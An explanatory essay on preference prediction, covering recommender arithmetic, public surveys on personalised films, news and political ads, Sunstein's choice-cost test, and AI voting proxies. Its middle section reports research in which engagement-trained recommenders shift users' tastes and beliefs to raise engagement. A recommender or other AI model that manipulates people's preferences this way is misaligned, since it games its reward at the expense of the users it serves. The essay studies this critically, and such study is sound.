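# Why preference prediction is welcome in some domains and objectionable in others

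## What it means to predict a preference

Preference prediction means estimating what a person wants, or would choose, from data about that person and about other people. Anyone who shops, reads or watches films online encounters it many times a day. For example, Ruth's shopping assistant reorders dishwasher tablets at breakfast because she has probably almost run out. On the train, a social media app shows her the news in an order computed for her alone. The app also shows her an advertisement from a political party about hospital waiting times, while her neighbour gets one from the same party about fuel prices. In the afternoon, an AI assistant messages her, unasked, to suggest moving a dentist's appointment she looks likely to miss. In the evening, a streaming service puts a road movie at the top of her screen, and she watches it.

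Each of the five events rests on a guess about Ruth. She is glad about the film and the tablets. The news feed makes her uneasy, and the advertisement would make her angry if she knew how the party had picked it. She hasn't made up her mind about the assistant's message. Many people would react much as she does, which is odd, because the methods behind the five guesses are similar.

### From behaviour to a score

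In the basic procedure, a service records what people do, compares people (or items) with one another, scores each available option, and shows the one with the highest score. For example, Netflix uses a member's viewing and ratings, the behaviour of members with similar tastes, and facts about a title, such as its genre and actors, to estimate how likely she is to enjoy it. It puts the strongest recommendations at the top.

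Suppose Ruth has rated two films out of five, and two other people have rated those films and two more.

| | Heist comedy | Courtroom drama | Road movie | Space epic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 2 | ? | ? |
| Colin | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Farah | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Colin's ratings of the two films all three have seen differ from Ruth's by a total of 1 point, and Farah's differ by a total of 3. One simple rule gives each person a weight of one divided by (1 + the difference). Colin gets 1/2 and Farah 1/4, so Colin's ratings count twice as much as Farah's. Ruth's predicted rating is then (2 × 5 + 2) ÷ 3 = 4.0 for the road movie and (2 × 3 + 5) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.7 for the space epic, so the service shows her the road movie. A plain average of Colin's and Farah's ratings would have favoured the space epic, by 4 to 3.5, so the weighting changed which film Ruth was shown. Changing what a person sees, hears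 or is offered on the basis of a prediction about them is called personalisation.

The arithmetic would work the same way if the columns were brands of detergent or campaign slogans instead of films. Larger systems do the comparison differently, but they too can work without knowing what is being rated. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes a technique that dominated the contest Netflix opened in 2006 to find a better predictor. The technique uses only a table of ratings to recover hidden attributes of films, something like "funny" or "informative", without any labels for them. It can also recover attributes of people. Netflix leaves age and gender out of its recommendations, but viewing patterns can stand in for such categories even when viewers haven't been asked about them.

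Social media companies rarely have ratings, so they predict actions instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains the formula that Twitter (now X) published in 2023. A model estimates the probability that a user will like a post, reply to it and so on, and the system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. With weights of 1 and 27, a post that Ruth has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of answering scores 0.10 + 0.135, or about 0.24. A post with a 2% chance of each scores 0.56 and ranks higher, though she is only one-fifth as likely to like it. The code X released in January 2026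 replaced hand-written rules with a model built on Grok, its parent company's language model, but according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, the system still predicts actions from a user's history and turns those predictions into scores.

Recommendation systems predict engagement less accurately than their reputation suggests. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5 in 100 on TikTok. That is accurate enough to be useful across millions of people. How much a wrong prediction matters to any one person depends on what someone does with it.

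### Four uses of a prediction

The mildest use is to recommend: show the predicted option and leave the choice to her. A bad film suggestion costs Ruth a glance.

A company can also act on the prediction, doing what she would probably want without waiting for her to choose. One product can do both. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant can show a customer items to review before checkout, reorder household staples, or buy a product automatically once it falls to a target price. The automatic purchase may involve little prediction if the customer has named both the product and the price. Reordering staples on a guess that she has run out involves more, and if the guess is wrong, she receives goods she didn't need.

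A prediction can also shape a message or a price. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, starts from a well-known example in behavioural economics, a cafeteria whose manager puts the healthy food at eye level because people tend to take what is there, and asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for every person who walked in. Websites can do this easily. A seller who can estimate the most Ruth would pay can charge her that. A party that can estimate which worry moves her can talk to her about that worry and to her neighbour about another. The streaming service uses its prediction to give Ruth the road movie she wants, whereas the party uses its prediction that she wants shorter hospital waits to get her vote. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on a definition that philosophers dispute.

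The fourth use is preference shaping, in which a system changes the person until she fits the options. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's tastes as a list of numbers *u* and an item's features as a list *x*, and takes the value she gets from the item to be the product *u*·*x*. The recommender chooses *x*, but what people watch alters what they like, so today's *x* affects tomorrow's *u*. If training rewards total engagement over months, a policy can score well by finding better items or by moving Ruth towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because the catalogue holds more thrillers than road movies. The reward is the same for equal engagement, however the policy achieves it. In the researchers' simulations, a recommender trained for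 the long run drove users' tastes towards a single point, and one built only to satisfy current tastes did so too, to a lesser degree. The paper acknowledges that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted shifting happens in practice, but the incentive exists regardless. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a shop whose system changes customers' tastes to raise sales, to their detriment, though no one at the shop intended it.

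### Wants and beliefs

Beliefs can shift as well as tastes. If Ruth comes to like thrillers, her new want is neither true nor false, but if she comes to think that hospital waits have doubled, her new belief is either true or false.

A ranking system estimates what a user will do next, whether it is ranking films or news posts. A film mostly entertains her, but a news post also leaves her with a claim about the world, and repetition alone can make a claim more convincing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) cites evidence that people who have seen a fake news story once find it more accurate afterwards, and notes that this presumably makes them more interested in similar stories. So a system that predicts only what people want can still change what they believe, whether or not anyone intends it to.

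The distinction between the two isn't perfectly sharp. Ruth wants a particular medicine because she believes it works, and if that belief is false, it undermines her reason for wanting the medicine. A liking for road movies depends much less on beliefs of this kind.

### What she clicks and what she would endorse

So far "what Ruth wants" has meant whatever her behaviour suggests. Economists call this her revealed preference, as opposed to her stated preference, which is what she says she wants. The two can differ greatly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping he would take it away. The guest would have welcomed the refill if the bowl had held salad.

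Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item there is some chance that the reflective self has had enough. There is also a chance, *p*, that the item hooks the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one regardless of what the reflective self wants. Suppose the reflective self gets value from 10 items on average, each worth 2 units, and every item consumed takes time that would be worth 1 unit to her elsewhere. The hooks add *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average. At *p* = 0.5 a session lasts 11 items and leaves her 9 units better off. At *p* = 0.9 it lasts 19 items and leaves her only 1 unit better off, although the longer session looks like a success on the company's charts. Above about *p* = 0.91 a visit leaves her worse off, so she deletes the app if she can foresee this.

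The host in this story means well, and Kleinberg and colleagues likewise assume a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. The problem comes from inferring what people want from how they behave. A profit motive can make it worse, but the problem occurs in their model even without one.

There is decent evidence of such a gap on social media. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) collected the posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown 806 users, along with the newest posts from accounts they followed, and asked users whether they wanted to see more like each one. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less than the newest ones, by 0.18. Both effects are small, but the reversal occurs in politics, which is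 also where Ruth is uneasy. Epstein and colleagues found something similar on X among 715 Americans. People followed accounts that fitted their stated values, but the feed then tended to promote the posts that fitted those values less. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Because the system weights replies so heavily, it can treat an argument as a sign that someone wants more posts like the one they argued with. The researchers have not yet tested that mechanism causally.

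Feeds should not necessarily just follow what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' own answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The gap also exists outside politics. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a music listener who wants calm tracks to work to, on a platform that earns more the longer autoplay keeps her listening.

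### Two accounts of autonomy

The regretted click and the cultivated taste both raise a worry about autonomy, which means governing one's own life by wants, values and judgments that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) traces an influential account of what makes a want one's own to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have wants about their wants. Ruth wants to keep scrolling, and she may also want not to be moved by that urge. On Frankfurt's endorsement account, she is autonomous when the want that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. In the strict form of this account, where the want came from is irrelevant. The encyclopedia's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on this strict form, an addict governs herself if she has no objection to her addiction, but not if she would rather resist it.

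Many philosophers find that hard to accept, because indoctrination could produce both the want and the approval of it. Indoctrination could also produce any further layer of approval. John Christman and Alfred Mele therefore argue that whether a want is one's own depends on the process that produced it. On this historical account, someone whose upbringing took away her ability to question her own attitudes is not governing herself, however content she is. But everyone's wants are shaped by influences they didn't choose, such as parents, friends and advertising. The account has to explain why some of these influences stop a want from being one's own and others don't.

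A feed that plays on urges Ruth regrets is objectionable on the endorsement account. If the feed has instead slowly turned her into a contented viewer of true crime, only a historical account could give grounds for objecting. But her fondness for road movies may have developed the same way, through a series of suggestions on a screen, and she doesn't mind that.

### The puzzle

Many people welcome preference prediction in some domains and resent it in others. This needs explaining because prediction systems use the same arithmetic to score films and political content, tastes in film can be shaped as readily as tastes in news, and people overconsume music as well as argument.

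There are six explanations, and they can overlap. An economist might say that people welcome prediction where choosing is a burden and object to it where they value making the choice themselves. A political theorist might point out that Ruth's choice of film affects only her, while her vote affects everybody. Some epistemologists would say that beliefs must be based on evidence and wants need not be, so fitting films to a person's taste is harmless in a way that fitting facts to it is not. Another explanation is that the wrong lies in manipulation, so what matters is how the influence works on Ruth, whatever its subject. Privacy researchers emphasize consent and context, because people object when information they gave in one setting is used in another. The last explanation is that it depends on whose interests the predictor serves. A good guess about Ruth helps her when it is made by someone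 working for her, but can harm her when it is made by someone who profits by steering her.

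## Where people accept prediction and where they object

Ruth's reactions are fairly typical. In surveys since 2018, people have mostly accepted personalised films and shopping, divided over personalised news, and objected most to personalised political advertising. The ranking is fairly stable, but the share of people who object varies widely. For personalised news, it ranges from 18% in one survey to more than half in another.

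### Germany, Britain and the United States in 2019

*Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence. It reports a late 2019 survey of 1,065 people in Germany, 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States. The researchers asked how acceptable it is for social media and other websites to collect and use data about a person, including past online activities, to personalise services. Respondents chose one of four answers, from "not acceptable at all" to "very acceptable". The table gives the share who chose one of the two accepting answers.

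| Personalised service | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Films and music | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Search results | 63% | 60% | 71% |
| News feeds on social media | 43% | 49% | 62% |
| Front pages of online newspapers | 48% | 46% | 60% |
| Political advertising | 39% | 39% | 49% |

(There was no neutral answer, so where the researchers report only the share who objected, the table shows the remainder.)

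Objection to personalised news is less general than objection to personalised political advertising. Most Americans accepted personalised news both in social media feeds and on front pages, and opinion in Germany and Britain was close to evenly split. Each sample had about 1,000 people, so a figure can be off by 3 points either way. The only clear majorities against personalised news were among Germans for social media feeds (57%) and Britons for front pages (54%). In both Germany and Britain, 61% objected to personalised political advertising, while Americans were almost evenly divided, with 51% against.

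Americans were more accepting than Germans of everything in the table. But the drop in acceptance from films to political advertising was similar in all three countries, at 38 points in Germany, 45 in Britain and 39 in the United States. So the countries seem to differ mostly in how much personalisation people accept overall, and less in which uses they prefer. News is a partial exception, since the drop from films to social media news feeds was about 35 points in Germany and Britain and 26 in the United States.

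In all three countries, respondents gave similar answers wherever they placed themselves on a seven-point scale from left to right. Gallup's *Major Internet Companies as News Editors* (2018) had already found that Americans of different parties held similar views on tailored content from internet companies. This similarity counts against the cynical explanation that people object to political targeting because they think the other side is better at it.

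### The acceptability gap

Kozyreva and colleagues also asked how acceptable it is to use personal information, such as age, income and political views, and recorded data, such as locations, searches and purchases. They then compared each respondent's average ratings of services, information and data. Depending on the country, 64% to 75% of respondents rated personalised services as more acceptable than both the information and the data, a difference the researchers call the acceptability gap. Only 13% to 16% showed no gap for either information or data.

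The size of the gap depends partly on which items were listed. Adding more sensitive items, such as the content of emails, lowers the average for data, even though a streaming service can recommend a film without that information. The question about data also asked specifically about its use for personalised advertising, so some respondents may have been rejecting the advertising. But the gap remains when a service is compared with the data it most obviously needs. In Germany, 77% accepted personalised shopping recommendations, while 44% accepted the recording of their purchase history. The figures were 82% and 47% in Britain, and 89% and 51% in the United States.

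Kozyreva and colleagues offer two explanations. People may value both convenience and privacy without having decided how to trade one against the other, or they may not realise how much a recommendation depends on data. The researchers support the second explanation with a finding that 74% of Americans did not know that Facebook kept a list of their interests and traits. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the question about services itself mentioned collecting and using data. Perhaps people judge data collection by its purpose, and imagine a bad purpose when a question doesn't state one.

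Whatever the cause, someone can welcome a prediction and still resent how a company arrived at it. Ruth may be glad of the road movie and dislike the fact that the service logged every film she gave up on. (How much people do to protect their privacy is a separate matter, and many do rather little.)

### Campaign messages and news editors

An older American survey shows the political contrast more sharply. *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (Smith, 2018) reports a Pew Research Center poll that asked 4,316 social media users about personalisation in May and June 2018. Of these users, 75% found it acceptable for a site to use their data to recommend local events. The share fell to 57% for suggesting friends, 52% for product advertisements and 37% for messages from political campaigns. A general dislike of advertising can't explain why acceptance was 15 points lower for campaign messages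 than for product advertisements, since both are paid attempts to persuade, on the same site and with the same sort of data.

Whether people accept prediction in news depends largely on the alternative. In *My friends, editors, algorithms, and I*, Thurman, Moeller and colleagues (2019) used an early 2016 survey of 53,314 online news consumers in 26 countries. Respondents judged three ways of getting news: selection by editors and journalists, automatic selection based on what they had read, and automatic selection based on what their friends had read. Overall, they rated selection based on their own reading slightly above selection by editors, and editors slightly above selection based on friends' reading. Their own reading came first in 19 countries, editors in six (including Germany, France and Brazil), and friends' reading in South Korea.

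The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, repeated the questions for *Attitudes towards algorithms and their impact on news* (2023). Only 30% of respondents agreed that selection from their own history was a good way to get news, against 27% for editors and 19% for friends. All three figures had fallen by 3 to 6 points since 2016, mainly because more people chose the middle answer.

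People who doubted one method usually doubted the others too, with a correlation of around 0.5 between answers about any two methods. Few people approved of selection by editors but disapproved of selection based on their own history. Thurman and colleagues caution that putting the three questions on one screen may have made the answers more similar, though they consider the evidence for this weak. If the correlation is mostly real, many of the people who dislike a personalised front page object to having anyone choose their news, rather than to prediction in particular.

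### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The most recent large comparison is in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which asked people in 27 markets how comfortable they felt using websites and apps that automatically select content based on their previous preferences.

| Content | Comfortable | Neither | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Music | 57% | 30% | 13% |
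| Online television and films | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Sports | 50% | 34% | 15% |
| News | 49% | 34% | 18% |
| Social media and video feeds | 43% | 34% | 23% |

Entertainment still ranks above news, but the differences are much smaller than in 2019. News is only 6 points behind films, and fewer than one person in five is uncomfortable with personalised news. News is also almost level with sport, which is hard to explain if people object to personalised news because it affects how they vote, since sport rarely does. Social media feeds, which mix news with jokes and holiday photographs, ranked below news. The list did not include political advertising, so these figures can't show whether the sharpest contrast of 2018 and 2019 has lasted.

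Work by the Reuters Institute in 2026 suggests one possible reason for the low score of feeds. People who prefer news from sources that share their point of view are a minority, but they are more likely to comment on news, share it and pay for it. A feed that learns from engagement would learn disproportionately from them, so the majority would see a selection that suits other people.

The 2025 survey also found modest interest in newer uses of AI in news. Of those surveyed, 27% would like AI to summarise articles, 24% to translate them, and 21% to build them a customised homepage. People were slightly more interested in AI that makes a story easier to read than in AI that decides which stories they see. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a separate six-country survey, found that the share of people using AI to get news had doubled, but only from 3% to 6%. Reuters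 Institute researchers describe a "comfort gap" in the same survey, with people preferring journalism led by humans, with AI helping behind the scenes.

Nearly all these questions are about what a system shows people, but in the case of Ruth's dishwasher tablets, the system acts on its prediction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has surveyed people about automatic purchases of this kind.

### Wording, familiarity and distrust

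People might give these answers without holding any principle about films, news and politics, because the wording of a question affects how they respond. Around half of Germans and Britons objected to personalised news in 2019, compared with 18% of people across 27 markets in 2025. Part of the difference is geographical, since people in Latin America, Asia and Africa tend to be more comfortable with personalisation than people in Western and Northern Europe. But the 2019 question mentioned data collection and offered no neutral answer, while the 2025 question referred to "previous preferences" and a third of respondents chose the neutral answer. If they had been made to choose a side and had split evenly, the 18% would have become 35%.

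Thurman and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 1,000 US residents by Joseph Turow and colleagues, in which 45% said they would, or might, want websites to show them news tailored to their interests. The figure fell to between 17% and 29% when the tailoring relied on tracking their browsing.

Wording of this kind moves all the answers up or down together, so it doesn't easily explain why films score higher than politics within a single survey, where every item follows the same opening words. But the wording of the items themselves can differ. Pew Research Center (2018) asked about using data to "recommend" events and friends, but to "show you" product advertisements and campaign messages. The two "recommend" items got the highest scores, perhaps because a recommendation sounds like a favour and being shown something sounds more like an imposition. It would be useful to know how people feel about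 a site that recommends a candidate's public meeting. The order of the items is a less likely explanation, because Pew randomised it.

Familiarity may also explain why people accept prediction in some domains more than others. Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) notes that many people are used to automatic selection of music and television on services such as Spotify and Netflix. Age differences fit this explanation. In 2025, 54% of people under 35 were comfortable with automatic selection on social media, compared with 38% of older people. In the Pew survey, two-thirds of users under 50 found friend suggestions based on their data acceptable, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over.

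Familiarity doesn't reliably lead to approval. According to MediaPost's *Americans Aren't Shocked By Targeted Ads, 88% Expect Them* (2026), nearly nine in ten Americans expect advertisements based on their interests. MediaPost takes this as good news for advertisers, but people can expect something without approving of it. In Kozyreva and colleagues' survey, far more people knew the term "targeted advertising" than "recommender systems" (58% against 12% in Britain), although recommendations were what they liked.

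People can also learn what is wrong with a system by using it for a long time. A 2025 survey by the consumer group Euroconsumers covered 3,351 young people in five EU countries. According to a summary by the Lisbon Council, a think tank, half of them saw benefits in algorithms, such as saving time, but 57% said algorithms kept them online longer than they had intended. Smith found that majorities of both younger and older users opposed campaign messages, so the age pattern largely disappears on that topic.

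Distrust of politicians is harder to rule out. Someone who thinks all political advertising is dishonest will reject the personalised kind too, whatever she thinks of prediction. To separate the two objections, researchers would have to ask about the same advertisement with and without targeting, and neither the Pew survey nor that of Kozyreva and colleagues did. Zhu, Dommett and Stafford (2025), in *What makes online political ads unacceptable?*, had 1,881 people evaluate political advertisements in 2022, and note that evidence about what exactly the public finds unacceptable in them is limited. The agreement between left and right suggests that people aren't just objecting to their opponents, but they may distrust politicians of every party.

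One question in the Pew survey concerned voting but didn't involve politicians. Smith reports that 82% of users found it unacceptable for a site to remind some people but not others to vote on election day. Most of them may simply dislike being treated differently from other people, or being experimented on, rather than having a special concern for elections. In the same survey, 78% also objected to a site changing its look and feel for only some users, which is one of the least harmful ways to treat people differently.

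People may also distrust companies. Ipsos' *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* found that 61% of respondents preferred oversight by an independent regulator, while 17% preferred leaving improvement to the industry. Such distrust could lower acceptance of every kind of personalisation, but it would hardly explain why the same companies' film suggestions are so popular.

The ranking is probably real, at least for entertainment and politics, because it recurs across countries, ages and parties. We do not know how much of the political result reflects people's views of prediction and how much reflects their views of politicians.

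### From attitude to justification

Even if everyone objected to personalised political advertising, they might be wrong to, because attitudes can rest on mistakes about how a system works. Some people told the Reuters Institute that they trust algorithms to choose news because programs go by data and have no opinions. Similarly, Thurman and colleagues found that people who doubted the news media's political independence thought less of selection by editors, but hardly less of selection based on their own reading history. They seem to believe that the software is insulated from the politics of the organisation running it. But news organisations can adjust that software or switch it off, so this belief is a poor reason to be comfortable with it.

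Majority opinion is also an odd basis for deciding what a company may do to an individual. In 2019, 23% of Germans found personalised film and music recommendations unacceptable, and the fact that the other 77% don't mind doesn't answer their objection. Most Germans also objected to personalised news feeds, while most Americans accepted them, so if majority opinion settled the question, the same feed would be wrong in Germany and acceptable in the United States. Some privacy theorists could accept that result, because they tie the proper use of information to the norms of a particular setting, but they would still have to explain why those norms are worth keeping.

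The acceptability gap also makes people's preferences hard to follow. If someone approves of shopping recommendations but disapproves of recording the purchases they are based on, no company can fully respect both answers. Counting how many people give each answer won't show which one to override.

Attitudes still matter. If a practice upsets most of the people subject to it, that counts against it, and legislators in a democracy have reason to care. But the reasons people give are more useful than the number who approve or object. The Reuters Institute collected comments on personalised news in several countries. People who were comfortable with it mentioned relevance, saved time, less bias and more variety. Those who were uncomfortable mentioned poor guesses, missing important stories, manipulation, loss of privacy and wanting to make up their own minds.

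Some of these complaints call for different remedies. Greater accuracy might satisfy a 61-year-old American woman who said the algorithm "is always wrong about me", but it would not help a 56-year-old Argentine man who disliked having news "imposed on or chosen for me". Someone who fears missing important stories might be content if every reader's front page kept the main news of the day. In the Reuters Institute's 2023 survey, 48% of respondents shared that fear, and in a Dutch study that Thurman and colleagues cite, it mattered almost twice as much as privacy to whether people accepted personalised news.

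The Reuters Institute suggests that people may like music and television recommendations partly because these spare them the effort of choosing. Campaign messages don't have this benefit, because hardly anyone is trying to choose one to watch.

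## The view that prediction is welcome where choosing is a burden

An economist might say that Ruth is happy with her shopping assistant because it spares her the dull task of buying dishwasher tablets, and a mistake leaves her with little worse than a spare packet in the cupboard. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, develops this explanation in detail and applies it both to systems that recommend and to systems that act on a prediction.

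He begins by asking why markets make people choose at all. In a shop, nothing happens until the customer picks something, an arrangement he calls active choosing. The usual defence is that no official knows how much Ruth wants dishwasher tablets compared with tea, so the best way to get goods to the people who want them is to let people pick. But if a seller could predict her purchases almost perfectly, this defence would be much weaker, and making her place the order herself would need another justification.

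Choosing also takes time and attention. Sunstein notes that many people would rather leave decisions about health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and that some would pay for the service. He uses the term "choice-requiring paternalism" for overriding their wishes by making them choose for their own good. For a person who doesn't want to choose, a default (what happens if a person makes no choice) can be more respectful than active choosing, although people often see defaults as the more paternalistic option.

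But a predictor learns what Ruth wants from the choices she makes. If a system does all her shopping, its records mostly show what the system bought, and it learns about her only when she complains or sends something back. Sunstein raises a related problem for Ruth herself. People learn by choosing, and they develop tastes and values they wouldn't develop if someone always chose for them.

### Decision costs and error costs

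Sunstein's test compares the cost of making a decision with the cost of getting it wrong, and makes some allowance for learning. It can be written as an inequality. A system should act on its prediction when

*E* − *L* > *q* × *C*

where *E* is the effort the person saves, *L* is the pleasure or learning she loses by not choosing, *q* is the chance that the prediction is wrong, and *C* is the cost of a wrong one. Otherwise it should let her choose. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule.

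| | Soap | Novel | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort saved (*E*) | £1.00 | £2.00 | £15.00 |
| Pleasure and learning lost (*L*) | £0.00 | £3.00 | £5.00 |
| Chance of error (*q*) | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of an error (*C*) | £3.00 | £8.00 | £0.05 |
| *E* − *L* | £1.00 | −£1.00 | £10.00 |
| *q* × *C* | £0.30 | £0.80 | under £0.01 |
| Result | Act | Let her choose | Act |

With these numbers, the assistant should order the soap, and that would hold unless it was wrong more than a third of the time. The novel is different because Ruth likes browsing and finds writers she hadn't heard of. She would lose more by not choosing than she would save, so even a perfect predictor should leave the choice of novel to her.

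Reading the manifestos takes Ruth an evening, and a single vote almost never decides an election. On the table's assumptions, her vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive and the better result is worth £5,000 to her, so a wrong vote costs 5p on average. These figures make automatic voting more worthwhile than automatic soap, which most people would find absurd. An error would cost far more if we counted the effects of her vote on everyone else, but that is a different explanation of why votes are special. One could also say that she learns much more from an election than the table's figures reflect. But then people who learn nothing from elections would have no reason to cast their own votes.

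The rule also assumes that Ruth never makes a mistake when she chooses for herself, but she sometimes buys the wrong soap. A fairer version would replace *q* with the difference between the system's error rate and hers. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and she is wrong 6%, only the extra 4 percentage points count against it. If she is wrong more often than the system, there is a case for acting on the prediction even when it saves her no effort.

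### Would people let a seller choose for them?

Sunstein surveyed people about what he calls predictive shopping, in which a seller uses data on a customer's past choices to make purchases she hasn't asked for. He asked roughly seventy students to assume the predictions were 99% accurate. Even so, 84% disapproved of automatic book purchases, while 69% approved of automatic purchases of household supplies.

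These answers fit the inequality well. If a wrong book costs £8, errors at 99% accuracy cost an average of 8p a book, so students who believed the accuracy figure can't have been worried mainly about errors. They may have wanted to keep the pleasure of choosing, or they may have disliked something that isn't in the inequality, such as letting a seller decide when to spend their money.

The contrast did not hold in a national sample of just under 500 people. Asked whether they would enrol in such a programme, 41% said yes for books and only 32% for household goods, a gap that is unlikely to be chance in a sample of that size. The students had said whether they approved, while the national sample said whether they would sign up, and someone can have nothing against automatic soap purchases without wanting them. But that alone doesn't explain why more people would enrol for books. Perhaps a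 parcel of well-chosen books feels like a present, whereas most people already buy soap with hardly any effort.

Sunstein writes that support for automatic household purchases was higher when people enrolled explicitly. His figures contradict this, because 32% said they would enrol, while 38% approved of the purchases without explicit enrolment. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that explicit enrolment increases support.

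Overall, he finds that most people reject predictive shopping and prefer to choose for themselves. In the 2019 survey by Kozyreva and colleagues, by contrast, large majorities accepted personalised shopping recommendations. The two surveys asked different people different things, but the gap is so wide that accepting recommendations should not be taken to mean accepting automatic purchases. The inequality helps to explain the difference. Once a shop has put the right tablets at the top of the page, Ruth can order them with one tap. An automatic purchase saves her only that tap, but she has to deal with every wrong parcel.

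Few people had used a service of this kind in 2014, and some may have changed their minds since. But if they minded losing the choice, then by the inequality, improved predictions alone give them no reason to enrol.

### A vote cast from past votes

Suppose officials predicted Ruth's next vote from her votes in the last six elections and cast it for her unless she told them otherwise. For a loyal supporter of one party, the prediction could be very accurate. Sunstein still rejects the idea, appealing to the "internal morality" of voting. He means, roughly, that citizens are supposed to take an active part in voting, so a vote inferred from old votes misses the point.

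Habitual voters are a difficulty for this argument. Someone who has backed the same party for forty years without reading a manifesto is hardly taking an active part, yet nobody proposes to discard her vote. Sunstein's defenders could reply that she had a chance to change her mind at each election, and that she did at least go and vote. Default voting would remove even this minimal participation. If the reply is right, the value lies in her casting the vote herself, and predicting her vote more accurately can't make up for losing that.

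Other writers have been more willing to delegate voting to software. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) includes a short story about Sylvia, who lives in a country where every voter has a "voting avatar", a software agent authorised to vote on their behalf. Hers has learned from her emails, her social media conversations and the votes she still casts herself every month. She also talks to it whenever it makes a wrong or debatable decision. César Hidalgo, a physicist, proposed something similar in a 2018 talk. According to Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician*, each citizen would train a personal bot, and the bots would negotiate legislation with one another, reducing or even replacing the role of human politicians.

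The case for such proxies is largely that they save voters effort. California's ballot in November 2024 had ten statewide propositions, along with judges, school boards and water districts, and the official guide ran to 128 pages. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) suggests that a proxy need not consult a voter whose past behaviour clearly indicates her position, and could ask her questions when her position is unclear. This is close to Sunstein's inequality, except that here the chance of error determines whether she hears about the vote at all. The article presents full delegation as speculative, but describes hypothetical ballots with hundreds of items, too many for any voter to get through unaided.

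Some evidence suggests that models can predict political choices better than party labels do. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policies taken from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models then predicted choices outside their training data more accurately than a rule that assumed left-wing and right-wing voters always prefer their own candidate's proposals. That rule is easy to beat, since many people disagree with their own side about something. But the result shows that a proxy could pick up some of those disagreements, which a vote for a candidate can't express.

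A political scientist who experimented on himself got more mixed results. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, he describes giving an AI model his views on how companies should be run, then asking it about a contentious shareholder proposal at Microsoft. It recommended the vote he would have cast, for the reasons he would have given. But he then found that changing a proposal's text could reverse the recommendation, so an accurate proxy may become inaccurate once the people drafting proposals know that software will read them.

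Shareholders have delegated votes for decades, and two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the business of recommending how to cast them. Critics usually complain that the firms are biased or too powerful, not that investors are failing to participate in company decisions. The objection to delegated voting is therefore specific to citizens, and people who make it need to explain what citizens get from voting that investors don't.

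Lechterman discusses two candidates. Many theorists of democracy think people work out what they want from politics by arguing with one another, whereas reading their wants from data presupposes that those wants already exist. If Ruth has never thought about the water board, she has no opinion for her proxy to find. But the proxy could still estimate what she would conclude after hearing both sides, and the estimate might be good, so this argument doesn't rule out a sufficiently capable predictor. Some engineers are trying to automate the discussion too. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents deliberate for their users, because human attention is too scarce for everyone to take part in person. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, the developers have already run it with real people.

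The other argument concerns agency. Even if the proxies chose exactly the laws that voters would have chosen, the laws wouldn't come from anything the voters did, and voters might feel like strangers in a society they didn't help make. Lechterman thinks it unclear how much this matters, and many people might accept it in return for much better government. He cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, which suggests that some already would. But replacing a politician is different from giving up one's own vote, and a person could want to replace politicians because she takes her vote seriously.

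AI Frontiers also warns that, over time, people who stop debating may lose the ability to do it, and that if they come to accept a machine's account of their opinions, they may stop having convictions of their own. That loss belongs under *L* in the inequality, but it builds up over many votes and is hardly noticeable in any one of them. A voter who considered each ballot separately could reasonably delegate every time and eventually no longer know what she thinks.

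In the United States the question may be partly legal. An opinion piece in The Fulcrum argues that the Constitution forbids counting any vote that a human did not explicitly cast. On the writer's reading, Ruth could still ask an AI system for advice and fill in the ballot as it suggested.

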